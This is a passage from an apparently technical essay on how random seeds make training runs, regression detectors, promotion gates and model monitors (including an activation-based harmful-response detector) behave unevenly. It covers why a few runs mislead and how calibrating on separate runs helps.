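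The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Henderson and colleagues trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so an extreme split is not hard to find, and the experiment shows only that five runs can mislead, not that they usually do.

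Even so, many researchers used fewer than five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every paper they reviewed, and some papers averaged only the best runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* recommends power analysis, which calculates how many runs an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. Agarwal and colleagues, whom Qin and colleagues cite, later recommended reporting intervals because single averages over so few runs mislead.

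*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes differences between independent runs as "lottery-like" and argues that they make deep reinforcement learning systems less practical for real tasks.

That literature is mostly about how well a policy performs. A dip detector adds another source of variation, because its detection rate depends on how a policy loses performance, and two policies with the same score can respond very differently to the same damage. Four runs is typical in the field, but it is even less adequate for counting rare blind runs than for comparing average scores.

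### Uneven rejections at the gate

The promotion gate was as uneven across runs as the detector. Each run had ten clean candidates, and the gate rejected none of them in two runs, four in another and five in the last. If nine rejections fell at random among the forty candidates, they would all land in two runs about 0.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence of clustering than the detector's misses because it rests on more cases.

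The published average, 22.5%, again matches no run. Operators would have seen no side effects from the gate in two of the four runs, and would have seen it discard about half of their retraining in the other two. The standard deviation across runs is 26.3 points, so a conventional 95% interval for the average extends from zero to 64%.

If unstable training caused these rejections, the rejection rate mainly measures the training process. Operators could then use a sudden rise as a warning that something is wrong with their retraining.

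### Healthy runs that set off alarms

Differences between runs can also cause false alarms. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tested a monitor on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while training continued. The monitor computed five statistics from the model's internal activations and did not measure the quality of its answers. One statistic was a version of RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions the activations spread over.

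Wang gave the model 300 steps of healthy training with each of three seeds. From each result, one copy continued with healthy training and three others continued with a fault or a change:

- a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) 15 times too high
- eight training examples repeated over and over
- a switch to mathematics problems, with larger adjustments than usual

The monitor measured each statistic every ten steps and ran CUSUM on it in both directions. Wang calibrated it on the healthy copies from two seeds and tested it on the copies from the third, then repeated this with each of the other two seeds as the test case.

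The detector caught all three kinds of change in every test, within 60 steps. But it also raised a false alarm on the healthy copy from each of the three held-out seeds, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, even though its thresholds were between 12 and 20 standard deviations.

The standard deviations measured how much a statistic varied within a healthy run, but did not include the constant differences between healthy runs. In one test, the RankMe statistic was 812.9 and 813.1 in the two calibration runs and 814.2 in the new run. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the new run was 2.4 standard deviations too high from the start. After subtracting an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations, CUSUM added about 1.9 at every measurement, which would take it past its limit of 12 in about seven measurements, or 70 steps. The false alarm actually came at step 60, and a higher limit would only have delayed it.

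Wang later subtracted each run's starting value, which removes a constant offset. This eliminated one of the three false alarms. The other two, at steps 140 and 240, remained because healthy runs also drift apart during training.

Two calibration runs were bound to be too few. If a threshold equals the worst value seen in two healthy runs, a third healthy run of the same kind has a one-in-three chance of exceeding it, because each of the three is equally likely to be the worst. With five independent statistics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%. In Wang's simulation with twelve independent statistics and two calibration runs, thresholds that had produced no false alarms during calibration produced false alarms in 98.5% of new runs.

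The seed even affected the direction of the change. When the learning rate was too high, the original version of RankMe rose with two seeds and fell slightly with the third. A detector that flagged only falls in this statistic would have missed the fault in two of the three runs, whatever its threshold.

Checking the model's loss on a fixed text worked better than the internal statistics. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the loss check raised no false alarms on the healthy copies and detected every change within 30 steps. The internal statistics were faster in only one of nine cases, by a single measurement. The experiment covers one small model and three seeds, but it gives no reason to replace a direct measure of performance when one is available.

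### When the detector is trained too

Qin and colleagues' detector is a fixed formula, so all of its variation comes from the policy it monitors. Many other monitors are neural networks with their own random seeds, and retraining one with a different seed can change its behaviour even if the monitored system stays the same.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate the risk that a response is harmful. They trained it with three seeds, which changed both the data split and the randomness in training. On Qwen3-8B responses in the S-Eval collection, its AUC was 0.984 with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across seeds, so all three versions ranked harmful responses above safe ones almost equally well.

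Their false-alarm rates were far less stable. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the average was 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Since the published rate for the main seed was 8.8%, the other two must have been about 6.2% and 3.2%. The highest rate was nearly three times the lowest.

AUC can stay stable across seeds while the false-alarm rate varies, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, one detector might score safe responses between 0.1 and 0.4, while another scores every response, safe or harmful, 0.2 higher. The two have the same AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the second flags some safe responses and the first flags none.

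Engineers can often correct this by choosing a new threshold after each training run, using safe examples the detector has not seen. Garg and colleagues do so in some of their other tests, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Their three-seed comparison probably understates the total variation, because all the detectors shared one component trained with a single seed.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that fails to rank anomalies above normal data. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Koran, Hojjati and Armanfard (2024) trained anomaly detectors with 25 seeds each on data from a water-treatment test plant. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms. One method, GDN, scored below 0.55 with three seeds, more than 25% lower than with the others. Another, MTAD-GAT, scored above 0.8 with some seeds and below 0.3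 with others.

Like the dip detector, GDN performed satisfactorily in most runs and failed severely in a few. The comparison is loose because the anomaly detectors themselves varied while the data stayed the same. If three seeds in 25 fail, an engineer who tested GDN with only four seeds would have about a 58% chance of seeing no failure.

When both the policy and the detector are learned, engineers need to vary the two seeds separately. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a bad result comes from a policy whose regressions are hard to detect or from a detector that trained badly, and these problems need different fixes.

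### Making detection less dependent on the run

The easiest improvement is to report results for each run. Reporting "three, three, three and none" instead of "nine of twelve" takes no more experiments and shows operators that the detector can miss every dip in a run. The same applies to false alarms and gate rejections. When there are too many runs to list, the worst run and the share of runs with no detections are more informative than the average.

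Operators can also repeat the severity tests on the policy they have deployed, which gives a curve of detection rate against damage. In Qin and colleagues' tests, two runs looked vulnerable on these curves, including the blind run. A full sweep like theirs takes 630 episodes per policy. For a physical packing arm, three copies at the smallest loss worth detecting would take 90 episodes.

However, the curve does not reliably predict detection during training. For seed 2024, it predicted a detection rate of roughly 75% at the injected noise level, but the rate during training was zero. Seed 42 looked about equally vulnerable on the curve, yet the detector caught every injection. A curve measured on a finished policy may not describe the policy earlier in training, so operators would have to repeat the measurement as training continues.

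If a run's curve shows that typical damage lies near the threshold, operators can lower the threshold for that run. With an average drop of 18.3% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a threshold of 12% would raise the chance of detection from 75% to about 91%. However, the 12% threshold would have caught only one of the three regressions that the detector missed.

A threshold in units of noise, as described earlier, helps if runs differ in how much their healthy scores vary. If a 15% threshold suits a packing arm whose dips vary by 4 points, an arm with half that variation can use 7.5% and have the same false-alarm rate.

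But this remedy can make a blind run worse. If the 4.8-point spread with seed 2024 were ordinary noise, the same rule would have set the threshold at 18%, making the detector even less likely to fire. Part of that spread comes from differences between damaged copies, so operators should estimate noise from repeated tests of an undamaged version. Wang's results also indicate that a threshold based on noise within one run does not carry over to a new run, because that noise omits differences between runs.

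Running more episodes per check has a similar limit. *Let's Play Again* (2019) distinguishes the variation in one trained agent's scores from the differences between agents that began with different seeds. Extra episodes average out only the first kind of variation. If the damaged policies with seed 2024 had really lost only about 10% against their baseline, a hundred times as many episodes would have measured that dip more precisely, but it would still have been below the threshold.

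Calibrating a detector on several runs and testing it on others directly addresses differences between runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends the same separation for training settings, with one set of seeds for tuning and another for evaluation. If the threshold for a single statistic is set at its worst value from n healthy runs, the next healthy run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of a false alarm, so a 5% chance requires 19 calibration runs. Developers who work in a simulator can probably collect that many, but the packing arm's operators cannot, because they have only one arm and one run.

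Operators could combine the two approaches. A simulator can supply enough runs to set a starting threshold and estimate how often blind runs occur. The operators can then introduce a few deliberate regressions on the real arm to test whether the detector works on the policy in service. If it misses all of them, the operators know before a real regression occurs that the run is blind. They can then lower the threshold, measure a new baseline or rely more heavily on the promotion gate.
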